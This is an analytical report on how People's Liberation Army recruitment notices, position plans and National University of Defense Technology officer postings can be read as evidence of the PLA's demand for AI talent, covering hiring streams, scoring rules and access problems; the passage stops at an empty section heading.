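# Military recruitment notices as evidence of the PLA's AI talent priorities

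## What are PLA recruitment notices, and whom do they hire?

People's Liberation Army (PLA) recruitment notices are public announcements in which China's armed forces invite people to apply for posts or training places. A notice usually lists the employing unit, the number of places and the accepted degree subjects. The PLA publishes very little else about its workforce, so analysts abroad read the notices for signs of which skills it is trying to build up, including artificial intelligence (AI). What a vacancy means depends on which of several hiring schemes the notice belongs to.

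### The PLA and its plans for AI

The PLA is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission (CMC) under Xi Jinping. It has four services (army, navy, air force and rocket force) and several smaller arms that support all four. Mei and Blasko point out in *Back to the Basics* (2024) that since 2019 Beijing has given only a round total of 2 million active-duty personnel, with no breakdown by service.

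In April 2024 the PLA broke up its Strategic Support Force, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies had estimated at about 145,000 people. Three arms took its place: the Information Support Force for military networks, the Cyberspace Force for cyber operations and the Aerospace Force for space. All three are obvious places to look for AI work. Comparisons of notices from before and after the change have to account for it, because a post that the Strategic Support Force advertised in 2022 could now belong to any of the three.

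The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a research university headquartered in Changsha, is not part of any service. China Brief's *PLA Officer Cadet Recruitment* (2023) lists 37 military academies, of which only NUDT and the National Defense University are directly under the Central Military Commission (CMC). NUDT trains future officers and also hires its own researchers and lecturers, so it appears in more than one kind of notice.

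The PLA's word for building AI into its operations, equipment and command is "intelligentization". In 2020 Xi named it as the last of three steps in modernising the force. According to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), each step builds on the one before. Mechanization supplies modern weapons in sufficient number and quality. Informatization draws digital data out of those weapons and connects them. This produces more data than people can handle, and intelligentization uses AI to manage it, automate weapons and speed up decisions. The term therefore covers much routine work, such as tracking stores and planning maintenance. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers with PLA ties and found that the writers worried about scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who know little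 about AI. Hiring AI researchers would help with the algorithms but would do much less to improve commanders' knowledge of AI.

### Four hiring streams

Civilian personnel (*wenzhi renyuan*) work in management or in professional and technical posts. They are not on active service, although the PLA can call them into it if necessary, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military begins recruiting 'civilian personnel'* (2018). The CMC's Political Work Department announces the hiring round each year on the Military Talent Network, the PLA's recruitment website. The announcement comes with a position plan, a table of every post with its employer, number of places and requirements. Individual employers also hand out brochures on campuses, but the systems engineering institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences tells readers of its brochure that the position plan and results are available only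 on the website (军事科学院系统工程研究院, 2026).

Each civilian post sets its own degree requirement. In 2022 the PLA advertised 25,616 civilian places, 3,928 of which required a doctorate. Engineering was the largest group with 6,074 places, followed by university teaching, office work and medicine; scientific research had 1,444. Most of this hiring keeps a very large organisation running. For the latest round, 吴 (2026), in *明起报名！2027年军队文职人员公开招考公告发布*, reprinted the official announcement of 4 November 2026, which gives no total number of places. Applicants can look up the posts only after registering and proving their identity.

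Directly selected officers are university graduates whom the PLA commissions without first sending them to a military academy. The scheme replaced the National Defense Student programme, which had prepared officers at 118 civilian universities and admitted its last first-year students in 2016. The hiring unit handles much of the recruitment itself. *Filling the Ranks* (Richter and Arostegui, 2026), a study of navy recruiting, describes graduates applying for a specific position and sending their documents to the navy organisation that wants to fill it. A bachelor's degree can be enough, but research employers require much more. NUDT's plan for 2026–2027 (国防科技大学, 2026) lists 11 posts for lecturers, researchers and an engineer, all of which require a doctorate. The PLA and the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force responsible for internal security, together recruited 3,600 graduates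 through the scheme in 2022, according to China Brief.

Non-commissioned officers (NCOs) are the corporals and sergeants who do much of the PLA's technical work. Some of them now come from civilian vocational colleges, which train them for the PLA in a specialty fixed when they enrol. The colleges and the provincial admissions authorities publish these places along with their ordinary ones. According to *Personnel of the People's Liberation Army* (Allen, 2024), a high-school graduate spends two and a half years on technical training specified by a particular service, then six months on military training, and enters the PLA with NCO rank. Allen counted 32 colleges in the programme in 2022, but the number of students admitted has to be found in each service's quotas.

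Academy cadets are mostly school-leavers who enter a military academy to become officers. They sit the *gaokao*, the national university entrance examination, and must also pass an interview, a medical and a political check. The Ministry of National Defense announces the yearly intake, and the provinces publish their own shares of it. For example, 广东省招生委员会办公室's *关于做好2019年军队院校招收普通高中毕业生工作的通知* (2019), which the Guangdong admissions office issued with the provincial military command, offered 275 places at 18 academies, 259 of them for men. Nationally, the PLA put the 2023 intake at 17,000, over 2,000 more than the year before. China Brief's breakdown for 2023 lists 14,772 high-school graduates at 23 academies, including 2,532 at NUDT. Cadets will not do an officer's job for years, so the PLA recruits them for its future needs.

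### How the civilian stream grew

The PLA's contract civilians are easily confused with its "civil cadre" (*wenzhi ganbu*), whom it employed for decades. Civil cadre were uniformed specialists on active service with officer status. They worked as doctors, engineers, teachers and performers, and the most famous was Peng Liyuan, Xi Jinping's wife. In 2005 the PLA started to hire civilians on contract for the same kinds of job. *People Win Wars* (Mei and Blasko 2020) found that reports had repeated the same figure for these contract civilians, 20,000, since 2006.

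The PLA later opened the posts to public competition. Beijing Review (2013) described the autumn 2013 campaign as the PLA's first unified recruitment of civilians from the public. It drew more than 100,000 online applications, and the PLA expected to take one candidate in 38, which works out to roughly 2,700 people.

Civilian hiring expanded substantially after the PLA revised its regulations in November 2017 to widen it. In July 2018 the PLA opened a recruitment drive under the new rules, which Xinhua called the first of its kind since the military reforms of late 2015. The first drive of any kind came five years earlier, so accounts that call the 2018 drive simply "the first" are wrong. The PLA advertised 9,297 civilian places in 2018 and, as Mei and Blasko report, hired 5,700 people. By 2021 it was advertising 27,821 places. A second revision of the regulations, in December 2022, added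 detailed rules on hiring, training and retirement. *军队医院文职人员招录现况与问题研究*, a Chinese study of hiring at military hospitals, explains that civilians under this system are one of the PLA's four basic categories of personnel, alongside officers, NCOs and conscripts.

Some of the rise in that curve probably reflects growing PLA demand for technical skill, but the civil cadre were disappearing over the same years. Mei and Blasko judged that by 2024 nearly all of them had retired, become officers or moved to civilian status. The PLA had also cut 300,000 active-duty posts by then. An engineer hired as a civilian in 2020 may well have replaced an engineer in uniform, in which case the vacancy was genuine but the unit gained no additional engineers.

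Even the Pentagon has confused these categories. Its 2023 report on the Chinese military gave a figure of about 450,000 for "officers and civilian personnel". Mei and Blasko recognised the number as their own 2020 estimate, which covered active-duty officers and civil cadre, who were also on active duty, but no contract civilians.

The PLA does not publish the total number of civilians it employs, so the current figure is unknown. Mei and Blasko say only that it is apparently many times the old figure of 20,000. Adding up the places advertised each year would not give the total either, because some places stay empty and some recruits leave.

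### Three kinds of AI-related worker

Reports on the PLA's search for AI talent often group together people whose jobs have little in common. Some recruits design, train or test AI systems. Others are engineers with related skills in software, electronics or control systems, who may never work on a machine-learning model. Still others operate or maintain equipment, such as drones, that may contain AI.

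In a September 2024 notice, the Academy of Military Sciences was fairly clearly looking for developers (军事科学院, 2024). One of its teams wanted graduates who would join the PLA and continue with postgraduate study. The team's work included systems for testing and evaluating AI, and tools that trace the origin of computer code and detect security flaws. It accepted degrees in artificial intelligence, computer science and software engineering, but also in intellectual property and supply-chain security, which suggests that even in a team that builds AI tools, not every recruit has to be an AI developer.

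The opposite problem arises with the CMC's audit office (中央军委审计署), which planned to hire about 130 civilians, including computing graduates, according to its brochure for the 2026 round. The computing graduates were to audit accounts, like their colleagues, and also build and maintain the office's information systems. Such a recruit may hold the same degree as a member of the Academy's team, so an analyst who counted every computing graduate as AI talent would include these auditors.

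The PLA recruits operators and maintainers largely through the NCO schemes. By 2020, according to Mei and Blasko, NCOs already held most of the key technical jobs in maintaining and supporting weapons and equipment. Someone who flies or repairs a drone needs to know how it behaves and what to do when it fails, which is a different skill from knowing how engineers trained its image-recognition software. So a large intake of drone technicians is evidence that the PLA expects to use many drones, but it is weak evidence about AI research.

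Two labels help distinguish these jobs when only the notice is available. An AI-labelled post names AI or a recognised AI technique in its title, duties or specialty requirement (the fields of study it accepts). An AI-adjacent post is open to fields such as computer science or control engineering and may or may not involve AI. Both labels describe the wording of the notice, so other evidence is needed to establish what the recruit will do.

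### Why analysts trust a vacancy

Still, notices have an advantage over much of what the PLA publishes about AI. Wang and colleagues warn that articles in military journals may not represent what the PLA does in practice, since an officer can write about swarms of autonomous weapons that no one has decided to build. An employer who advertises a post needs someone to fill it, at least on paper, and has to describe the requirements well enough for strangers to judge whether they qualify, because asking for the wrong degree would attract the wrong applicants. Notices do sometimes exaggerate when describing the work (the Academy's notice compares the Academy to an aircraft carrier of military research), but exaggeration is less likely in the column for accepted degrees.

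The format is also stable, which makes it reasonable to compare one year with another. 中央军委政治工作部 issued both the 2026 civilian recruitment announcement, *2026年军队文职人员公开招考公告*, and the one for 2027. Both were based on the same regulations and covered the same two classes of post.

One entry in NUDT's plan for directly selected officers is for an engineer at the university's test and training base in Xi'an. The single place is for a man with a doctorate, whose earlier degrees must all come from China's "Double First-Class" list of favoured universities and disciplines. The eligible fields are computer science, control engineering, management science and software engineering. The entry shows that the base is seeking a uniformed officer with advanced training in computing or systems. These fields make the post AI-adjacent, but the entry does not show whether the work involves AI, because NUDT describes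 the duties only as "scientific research". Applicants can decide whether to apply without knowing the project, so the university has no need to name it.

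## How does a civilian vacancy get approved, advertised and filled?

Before a PLA unit can advertise for a civilian engineer, it needs an authorised post. *淺析共軍文職人員制度*, a paper from the scheme's early years by the Taiwanese captain 蔡承瑋 (2009), explains that the PLA hires civilians within its establishment (*bianzhi*), the official allowance of people for each unit. *探討習近平時期之軍隊文職人員制度*, by the retired Taiwanese colonel 謝游麟 (2022), lists establishment, the creation of posts and recruitment separately in its account of the 2017 regulations. Creating a post and recruiting for it are therefore separate decisions, and years may pass between them. By 謝游麟's figures, Xi's reforms enlarged the civilian establishment from 40,000 to more than 200,000, so a unit that advertises in 2026 may still be filling a place from that expansion.

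The current regulations took effect on 1 January 2023, according to Xinhua's *China enacts revised regulations for PLA civilian personnel management* (2023). The CMC issued them in a joint decree with China's cabinet, the State Council (2023), which printed them in its gazette. The yearly announcement is based on them, but neither the 2026 announcement nor the guide for applicants explains how a unit asks for a place in the position plan, or who can refuse. Applications later go through the unit, its service or regional command, and the CMC's Political Work Department, so the unit probably proposes a post, the command checks the proposal, and the department merges everything into one plan. GMT8 Press' *In 2026, the open recruitment of civilian personnel in the military* (2025) gives "scientifically set position requirements" as one aim of the 2026 round, which suggests that someone above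 the unit at least reviews the wording. An AI-labelled post in the plan is fair evidence that a command accepted both the vacancy and the degree requirement, but it doesn't show when the need arose.

### The 2026 round, step by step

The Political Work Department published the 2026 plan and guide on the Military Talent Network and two phone apps. Registration ran from 3 to 9 November 2025. Each applicant could choose only one post in the PLA, so an obscure unit might get no applicants while a popular one had to reject good ones. Political work staff at the top-level organisations (the services, the regional theatre commands, the CMC's own departments and a few others) checked each application against the requirements, usually within about two days. Applicants could move to a different post on 12 and 13 November, and then paid 50 yuan for each exam paper.

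Serving soldiers could not apply, and the PLA's existing civilian personnel generally could not either. This matters for counting talent because successful applicants normally come from outside the force, though veterans are also eligible.

The written exam took place on 14 December, with a general paper in the morning and a specialist paper in the afternoon. The Political Work Department then set each paper's pass mark so that 90% of candidates would reach it. Separate pass marks were new in the 2026 round, according to a summary of the rules by the state broadcaster CCTV, *军队文职人员公开招考，今起报名！这些事项要注意* (2026). The department shortlisted candidates for each post by their total mark, considering only those who had passed both papers.

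The employer handles most of the remaining steps. It inspects original degree certificates, and it or its parent organisation interviews the candidates. After a medical examination, the employer ranks everyone still eligible and provisionally selects 120% of the number it needs, for example twelve people for ten places.

The surplus exists partly because of political vetting, which comes next. Local conscription offices organise the vetting and the police carry it out. It covers the candidate's views, religion, contacts and travel abroad, and the political background of close family. Candidates can be rejected for recorded contact with foreign organisations or people whose political background the authorities consider complicated. Graduates of foreign universities may apply, but the rule on foreign contacts could cause difficulties for AI researchers, many of whom have worked with colleagues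 abroad.

The employer fills its places from those who pass, in order of total score. The names of the proposed recruits are then published online for five working days, with their sex, exam number, post and the lowest successful score, so that the public can object. If someone withdraws, the employer takes the next person in the ranking. From May 2026 the top-level organisations could approve the appointments and report them to the Political Work Department. New staff serve probation, usually for six months, and those in technical posts sign a contract.

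### The scoring formula

The general paper, the specialist paper and the interview each carry 100 marks. 中央军委政治工作部 gives the formula as

total = 0.3 × general paper + 0.3 × specialist paper + 0.4 × interview.

Suppose two people compete for one computing post. A machine-learning specialist scores 60 on the general paper, 90 on the specialist paper and 80 in the interview, so her weighted total is 18 + 27 + 32 = 77. Her rival, an all-rounder, scores 85, 70 and 80, so his is 25.5 + 21 + 32 = 78.5. He wins by 1.5 points, although she scored 20 marks higher on the paper that tests the subject of the job. She would have needed more than 83.75 in the interview to overtake him.

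The spouse or child of a serving soldier gets five bonus marks on the general paper, which add 1.5 points to the total. If he qualified for these, she would have to score above 87.5 to overtake him.

The navy runs a separate exam for civilians in skilled trades, who are outside the national round, and modelled its syllabus on the national one. The navy syllabus, *海军公开招考专业技能类文职人员理论考试大纲*, includes Marxism, Xi Jinping's political thought, Chinese history and culture, law, science and current affairs. If the national general paper is similar, engineers have to revise a good deal of material unrelated to engineering.

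The formula is more favourable to specialists than the example may suggest, because the interview also concentrates on professional knowledge and skill. According to the guide from 中央军委政治工作部, employers may ask candidates to defend their work, give a trial lecture, operate equipment or take an ability test. Professional competence therefore nominally accounts for 70% of the total. But the two papers count equally at the shortlisting stage, where the specialist in the example has 150 marks and her rival has 155. A cutoff of 152 would exclude her from the interview.

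The specialist paper is also fairly broad. The Political Work Department sets its syllabuses by professional field and academic discipline, so the interview is probably an employer's first chance to find out whether a computing graduate knows anything about, for example, training a vision model. This may work well enough for ordinary software and network posts, but it is a poor way for a laboratory to find one particular kind of researcher, and the PLA has a different route for recruiting such people.

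### The route without a written exam

Applicants for posts that require a doctorate can skip the written exam and go straight to interview. So can applicants for certain posts that require a master's degree in science, engineering or medicine from China's "Double First-Class" list. Under the guide, a master's degree qualifies only if the state has listed the university for that discipline, so a computing master's from a famous university does not qualify if its computing discipline is not listed. The top-level organisation must approve each applicant for interview. Selection then depends mainly on the interview, followed by the usual medical and political checks.

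The first batch of these posts appears with the main plan in November. The Political Work Department can release more batches later, on no fixed schedule, so a count based only on the November plan will miss some of the PLA's openings for the most qualified candidates. A post in a later batch may reflect a new need or be an old vacancy that drew no suitable applicants.

Use of this route is a sign of demand, because the PLA has no general shortage of applicants. *直击公开招考* (2021), an article in the PLA's own newspaper, reports that more than 260,000 candidates sat the exam in May 2021. There were 27,821 places on offer that year, or about one for every nine candidates. With so many applicants, the PLA has little reason to waive the exam unless it wants people who are harder to recruit, such as those with doctorates, who have other offers and may not want to revise Marxism for a job. The rules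 also exempt them from the exam fee and let them finish their degrees up to five months later than other applicants.

Eligibility for the exam-free route follows largely from the degree requirement, so an analyst who treats "requires a doctorate" and "no written exam" as separate signs of demand is counting nearly the same fact twice. Much of the demand is also medical. The PLA General Hospital in Beijing planned about 600 civilian posts for 2027, more than 200 of them without a written exam, according to 中国军网's *今晚19：30，2027年军队文职人员公开招考系列直播第3场！* (2026). Nearly 400 of the 600 were medical. The route is evidence of demand for AI talent only where the specialty or duties also point to AI.

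### Reading a position plan, field by field

A small 2024 table from the PLA's culture and arts centre (解放军文化艺术中心), covering its office posts, shows the usual layout. It refers applicants to the Military Talent Network for the number of places and any restriction by sex.

| Field | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The organisation with the vacancy | The team or laboratory that needs the recruit |
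| Post title and grade | Management or technical work, and its level | The recruit's influence over a project |
| Duties | The broad type of work | The system or weapon involved |
| Number of places | How many people the employer may take | Whether they add to the staff or replace leavers |
| Source category | Whether new graduates, experienced people or both may apply | Which of them the employer prefers |
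| Degree | The minimum level of training | Whether the daily work needs that level |
| Specialty | The disciplines the employer will accept | Which of them the recruit will have, or use |
| Other conditions | Party membership, type of university, particular skills | Why the employer wants them |
| Location | The city | Where the PLA will use the results |

The arts centre's table shows how the specialty column, which analysts search most readily for AI, can mislead. One entry is for a junior official to do organisational work in an office. For applicants with postgraduate degrees, the accepted specialties are Marxist theory, Chinese language and literature, and systems science. Systems science is the mathematical study of complex systems and is also relevant to military AI research, so a keyword search could wrongly identify the post as technical. The duties column shows that the work is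 organisational, so it helps to read the two columns together.

Duties can be equally vague in technical posts, as in NUDT's "scientific research". The notice's other conditions sometimes help show what the work involves. A requirement for experience with a named programming tool would be better evidence of the work than a list of six acceptable degrees. A requirement for Party membership, which the arts centre sets for its archivist, is evidence of trust and access and has little to do with technical content.

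Under the guide, people with higher degrees may apply for posts that ask for lower ones, but they need a degree in the right subject at the level the post names. For example, someone with a doctorate still needs a bachelor's degree in chemistry to apply for a post limited to that degree. Similarly, someone with a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a doctorate in machine learning could not apply for a post limited to a bachelor's degree in computer science. A second degree counts if it meets the requirements, but a minor does not. Foreign degrees are judged by whether their core courses match. A long list of specialties may therefore be an attempt to admit people whose degree at the required level is in a different subject, so it is weak evidence that the work covers every subject listed.

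The post title gives the grade, and the 2026 round was mainly for management posts up to "grade-seven clerk" and technical posts up to the intermediate level, with an upper age limit of 35 for the junior grades and 45 for the higher ones. Senior engineers and heads of laboratories are above these grades, so the PLA has to find them through promotion or other kinds of recruitment. Under these rules, a recruitment plan would include many junior programmers and no senior AI scientists whatever the PLA's ambitions, so the absence of senior scientists is not evidence that the PLA lacks them or does not want them.

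### What changed for 2027

The 2027 round has the same formula and almost the same calendar. Registration ran from 5 to 10 November 2026, the exam is due on 13 December, and approvals can start in May 2027. The main change is that the posts are now visible only after an identity check. The 2026 guide advised applicants to download the whole table and look through every post. For 2027, CCTV explains, applicants must first scan a code with the state's online identity app. Analysts abroad will probably have to rely on brochures and whatever applicants copy out. If foreign studies find fewer AI posts for 2027 than for 2026, lost access is the first explanation to check.

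The last stage of hiring has also become a little harder to follow. In 2026 the top-level organisations had to post the names of proposed recruits on their own websites as well as on the Military Talent Network. 吴's reprint of the 2027 announcement mentions only the Network.

The 2026 announcement generally let people with new doctorates apply for intermediate technical posts without a professional title, the formal rank that Chinese engineers and researchers acquire during their careers. The 2027 announcement omits this general waiver, so whether they need a title depends on the conditions of each post. It is too early to know whether employers will require titles more often.

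### From notice to working employee

In the 2026 round, the shortest possible wait was about six months, from when registration opened on 3 November 2025 to the first approvals in May 2026. After six months of probation, the earliest recruits would have become established employees in November 2026, a year after the notice.

Many would have taken longer. Final-year students had until 31 July 2026 to obtain their degrees. One who started work then would have done so nearly nine months after registration opened, and would have finished probation at about the end of January 2027. Candidates on the route without a written exam could obtain their degrees as late as their appointment, up to 31 December 2026. They could start work almost 14 months after the notice and finish probation almost 20 months after it, so the people with the most advanced training may be the last to arrive. These figures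 exclude the time the unit spent getting the post approved, which nobody outside the PLA can measure.

The year in a round's name does not reliably indicate any of these dates. The 2021 exam took place in May 2021, but the 2026 exam took place in December 2025. The *2023年军队文职人员公开招考报考指南* (2023) calculated its age limits from January, which fits a round that opened at the start of the year. The 2023 and 2026 rounds therefore opened about two years and ten months apart, so an analyst who plots AI posts over time should use the date registration opened.

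## What do National University of Defense Technology postings ask for?

NUDT (国防科技大学) published its 2026–2027 plan for directly selected officers in September 2026. The plan has 11 posts with one place each, and ten of the posts are for men only. All 11 have the same rules on degree level and type of university as the engineer's post in Xi'an.

Employers have more control over these appointments than over civilian ones. In a similar round, the National Defense University (国防大学, 2025) checks each applicant's degrees and may ask experts to help make a first selection. The provincial military authorities arrange the medical and political checks, and the employer then assesses the remaining candidates in person. A college that wants a machine-learning specialist can therefore advertise for computer scientists and choose one with that specialty at the in-person assessment.

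### Eleven posts, by college

| College or unit | Posts | Work | Accepted disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2 | Research | One post: computer science, software engineering, integrated circuits. The other: quantum information, computer science, physics |
| Electronic science | 1 | Research | Electronic science (quantum electronics) |
| Test and training base, Xi'an | 2 | Research | Engineer: computer science, control engineering, management science, software engineering. Assistant researcher: computer science, control engineering, communications engineering, electronic science |
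| Electronic countermeasures, Hefei | 2 | Teaching and research | Both: communications engineering, computer science, cybersecurity, software engineering. One also accepts electronic science, the other surveying and mapping |
| Aerospace science | 1 | Teaching and research | Aerospace science, aircraft design |
| Meteorology and oceanography | 1 | Teaching and research | Atmospheric science |
| Foreign languages, Nanjing | 1 | Teaching and research | International relations, diplomacy, global governance |
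| Military and political basic education | 1 | Teaching and research | Marxist theory, political science, Party history |

The share of NUDT's new officer posts on this page that are for AI talent depends on which disciplines count as AI. It is 0% if a post must name AI or intelligent science as a discipline, 55% (six posts) if posts open to computer scientists count, and 64% (seven posts) if electronic and communications engineering count as well.

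The seventh post, which only the broadest definition includes, is one of the least likely to involve AI, because NUDT restricts it to quantum electronics, the branch of physics behind lasers and atomic clocks. One of the six computer science posts may not involve AI either. It is also open to candidates in quantum information and physics, and the college probably wants someone to work on quantum computing.

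None of the 11 posts lists AI as a discipline, which is fair evidence that NUDT reserved none of them for AI specialists. The university can be specific, as the quantum electronics post shows, and other PLA employers do name AI, as the Academy of Military Sciences did in its 2024 notice. But NUDT mostly uses the broad headings of the state's list of disciplines, and an AI researcher may well have a doctorate in computer science or control engineering, so an AI specialist could still get one of the posts.

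There are only 11 posts, so a single post changes the share by nine percentage points. NUDT has more than 7,000 teaching and research staff, and all 11 recruits would add less than 0.2% to that number.

### AI inside other disciplines

*2026年博士研究生招生简章*, the doctoral admissions brochure from NUDT's graduate school (2025) for 2026 entry, is a better guide to what these disciplines cover. It lists the research topics each supervisor offers. In the computer college, 40 of the 57 supervisors who take computer science students offer AI as a topic, so a post there for a computer scientist could easily involve AI.

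It could also involve AI only incidentally. Only 13 of the 40 supervisors list AI first. Most of the others list it after a subject such as processor design, networks or system software. The college's post for computing, software or integrated-circuit graduates could go to somebody who designs AI chips, a topic one supervisor offers, or to somebody who works on ordinary processors.

None of the doctoral topics in the electronic countermeasures college mentions AI. Supervisors there work on jamming and deceiving enemy electronics, optical reconnaissance, and cyber operations. These fields can all use machine learning, but the college's two posts look more like cyber or electronic warfare jobs open to computer scientists than AI jobs.

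Excluding those two and the probable quantum post leaves three of the six computer science posts, or 27% of the plan. Two of the three are at the Xi'an test base, which does not admit its own doctoral students and so has no list of topics to check. The 27% is a judgement, and another analyst might reasonably include the Hefei posts.

The three definitions can also miss AI work. In 2023 NUDT's aerospace college advertised for researchers. Its notice, *国防科大空天科学学院2023年诚邀英才*, listed 14 specialities under aerospace science, including visual navigation and "intelligent gaming" for aircraft, which here means getting an aircraft to make better decisions than an opponent. The college's 2026 lecturer post also accepts candidates in aerospace science. If the new lecturer works on intelligent gaming, the post will involve AI, but none of the three counts includes it.

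### Lecturers and researchers

NUDT describes the work in five of the 11 posts, for four assistant researchers and an engineer, as "scientific research". It describes the work in the other six, all for lecturers, as "teaching and research". Four of the five research posts accept computer scientists, compared with two of the six lecturing posts.

A research post is the more direct sign that a laboratory needs technical help now. These recruits are unlikely to lead a project, because assistant researcher is a fairly junior title, equivalent to lecturer and one level below associate professor.

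A lecturer vacancy may have a more mundane cause, such as a retirement or a course that needs a teacher. NUDT has a large cadet intake and many courses to staff. But a lecturer who teaches computing to several hundred future officers could eventually do more to improve commanders' poor knowledge of AI than an assistant researcher on one project. However, the two computing lecturers will work in the electronic countermeasures college, so their students are more likely to specialise in electronic warfare or cyber operations than to command combat units.

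Lecturers also do research, so a count of research talent should include them. An analyst can reasonably report them separately, provided they are not treated only as teachers.

### What NUDT asks of senior recruits

The officer plan is for people who have just finished a doctorate. NUDT recruits established scientists by other means, including a national grant scheme for young researchers working abroad. In September 2024 it invited these researchers to apply for the 2025 round with its support (国防科技大学, 2024). Applicants had to have been born in 1985 or later and normally needed at least three years' work at an overseas university, research institute or company. Grant winners would immediately become professors, earning at least 550,000 yuan a year and receiving 3 to 10 million yuan for research. They would have to give up any overseas job and work full-time in China for at least three years.

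These terms are surprising because the PLA is suspicious of foreign contacts when it vets civilians. NUDT evidently thinks some scientists with long experience abroad are worth recruiting anyway.

Sina Finance's copy of the notice includes a table of the disciplines that 14 NUDT units wanted. None named AI. Ten accepted computer science, and an eleventh accepted electronic or communications engineering, so 0%, 71% and 79% of the units meet the three definitions. These percentages are not comparable with those from the officer plan, because each line lists every discipline a unit might want, without the number of places. Even the foreign languages college accepted computer scientists, perhaps because it has a doctoral topic in language processing.

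One of the 14 units was the 63rd Research Institute in Nanjing, which works on the security of the electromagnetic spectrum. The university's table gave six disciplines for it, including computer science and software engineering. The institute also published its own invitation for the same scheme, under the university's name, which listed the same six disciplines plus artificial intelligence. A keyword search would find AI recruitment in the institute's version but not in the university's, although the employer, scheme and terms were the same. Most likely, the institute's staff described their needs more fully than the university's personnel office did.

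### The missing College of Intelligence Science

The 2026–2027 officer plan has no posts in four of the 11 colleges that take doctoral students: the College of Science, the College of Advanced Interdisciplinary Studies, the College of Systems Engineering and the College of Intelligence Science. The College of Intelligence Science is the first place one would look for AI posts.

The doctoral brochure confirms that the College of Intelligence Science does a great deal of AI work. Its supervisors offer machine learning, deep reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), self-driving vehicles and the control of robot swarms. The college also has 15 of the 26 supervisors in *junshi zhineng* (军事智能), a discipline about the military use of AI that four colleges offer. The term is usually translated as "military intelligence", which misleadingly suggests spying. The supervisors'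 topics include combat with unmanned systems, precision strike and the testing of drone swarms. Only people already in the PLA, whether in uniform or as civilians, can apply.

The college is a little less focused on AI than its name implies. Of its 102 doctoral places for civilian students in 2026, 44 are in mechanical engineering, where topics include vibration and noise control. Even so, an officer plan that omits this college is a poor sample of NUDT's AI work.

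The dullest explanation for its absence is that it had no suitable vacancy that year. With so few posts, some colleges were bound to miss out. The plan places nine posts in colleges and two at the test base. If each of the nine had been equally likely to go to any of the 11 colleges, the chance of a particular college getting none would have been

(10/11)⁹ ≈ 0.42.

A lottery would have left out between four and five colleges on average, and four were left out. Intelligence Science is larger than most, with 102 of the university's 764 civilian doctoral places. Even if posts were distributed in proportion to those places, its chance of getting none would be (1 − 102/764)⁹, or about 28%. NUDT does not allocate posts by lottery, but a gap this likely to arise by chance needs no special explanation.

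Another possibility is that the college trains its own doctoral-level officers. NUDT planned 50 doctoral places in 2026 for new master's graduates who would join the PLA and had to meet the same conditions as directly selected officers. Eight of the places were in Intelligence Science, five in mechanical engineering and three in control engineering. The college also teaches serving officers, whose numbers NUDT publishes only on the military's internal network.

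This supply doesn't explain the absence very well. The computer and electronic science colleges had eight such places each and still advertised for officers, while the College of Advanced Interdisciplinary Studies had no such places and did not advertise for officers. The supply would also be slow to arrive. A military doctorate in engineering normally takes four years, so someone who started in 2026 would finish in about 2030, and the PLA might then send them elsewhere.

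The college may instead be hiring civilians. It was one of the 14 units in the 2024 overseas notice, where it asked for specialists in control, electrical and mechanical engineering, instruments, optics and computer science, so it was then looking for senior staff, at least in principle. Other NUDT colleges use several routes at once. NUDT's College of Science (2022) advertised for officers, civilian personnel, contract staff and postdoctoral researchers in a single notice, and it too is missing from the 2026–2027 officer plan. In *高薪引才,高端育苗!*, NUDT's aerospace college (2024) offered successful applicants to the overseas scheme a choice of a permanent civilian post, a commission or a contract of at least five years. The same scientist could therefore be counted in any of three sets of personnel figures.

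Private recruitment is the hardest explanation to test because it would leave little trace. There are signs of informal contact elsewhere in the PLA's research system. In its 2024 notice, the team at the Academy of Military Sciences (军事科学院) asked candidates to email their CVs and research results before applying officially, and would use these to decide who went on to the medical and political checks. NUDT's aerospace college selects promising scholars for a pool each year and helps them with later grant applications, so it may have known them for years before they appear in an official list. But both employers advertised these arrangements, so they are not evidence that Intelligence Science recruits in secret.

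The plan may also be incomplete. The National Defense University (国防大学) notice was for its second batch of officer recruits in 2025, and NUDT could also add posts later in the cycle. An analyst who finds no Intelligence Science post in September should check again before concluding that NUDT offered none that year.

No vacancy and civilian hiring are the most plausible explanations, and both may be true, since a college can have no officer post to fill and still need civilian engineers. The civilian position plan for 2027 would help settle the question, but it is behind the identity check that the PLA introduced in November 2026.

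## Which units can be seen in civilian vacancies, and which cannot?

The 2026 civilian position plan would be the best source on AI jobs across the whole PLA, but no complete copy seems to be openly available outside the Military Talent Network. There is therefore no public count of the 2026 posts that name AI, intelligent science, data science, machine vision or unmanned systems. Only scattered brochures and extracts from individual employers circulate. Some are quite detailed, but which units they cover is largely a matter of chance.

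### Getting at the plan

The PLA has published very little about whether people abroad can open the Military Talent Network. The 2026 guide from 中央军委政治工作部 gives two web addresses and two phone apps but no rule about foreign visitors. It does require applicants to register with a Chinese identity number, and the system checks their name, number and photograph against a police identity service. In 2026, but not in 2027, applicants could download the plan before this check, so in principle a reader without a Chinese identity card could have done the same.

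If the website doesn't open from abroad, foreign access may be blocked, or the site may work badly with newer software. The guide recommends Internet Explorer 8, which dates from 2009, or later. Trying the same address from inside China and from several other countries would help show which explanation is right.

Some of the website's files can be reached individually. For example, a guide to posts at the PLA's arts centre, 解放军文化艺术中心 (2023), is a separate document at the second of the two addresses, and outside indexes list it. A file found this way is authentic, but it covers only one employer.

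Most outsiders have to work from copies that universities and local governments post for job-seekers. These copies are often incomplete. For example, a Shanghai government website's copy of the 2024 table of 解放军文化艺术中心 omits the numbers of places. University careers offices may also trim a long table to suit their own students. If a physics department keeps only the rows that mention physics, its copy will omit most of the computing posts.

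A notice can also be much older than its posting date. In May 2026 Sichuan University's careers website posted a brochure from 军事科学院系统工程研究院, the systems engineering institute of the Academy of Military Sciences. The brochure describes the institute's achievements in the seven years since its founding in September 2017, so it was probably written in 2024. An analyst who relied on the posting date would mistake two-year-old needs for new ones.

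Even the full table would need some cleaning before anyone counted the posts in it. Under the rules from 中央军委政治工作部, some posts are open only to the spouses of serving soldiers and to close relatives of personnel who died in service. An employer might create a restricted computing post partly to help a family, so such a post is weaker evidence of technical demand than one open to everyone.

### Eight units of one institute

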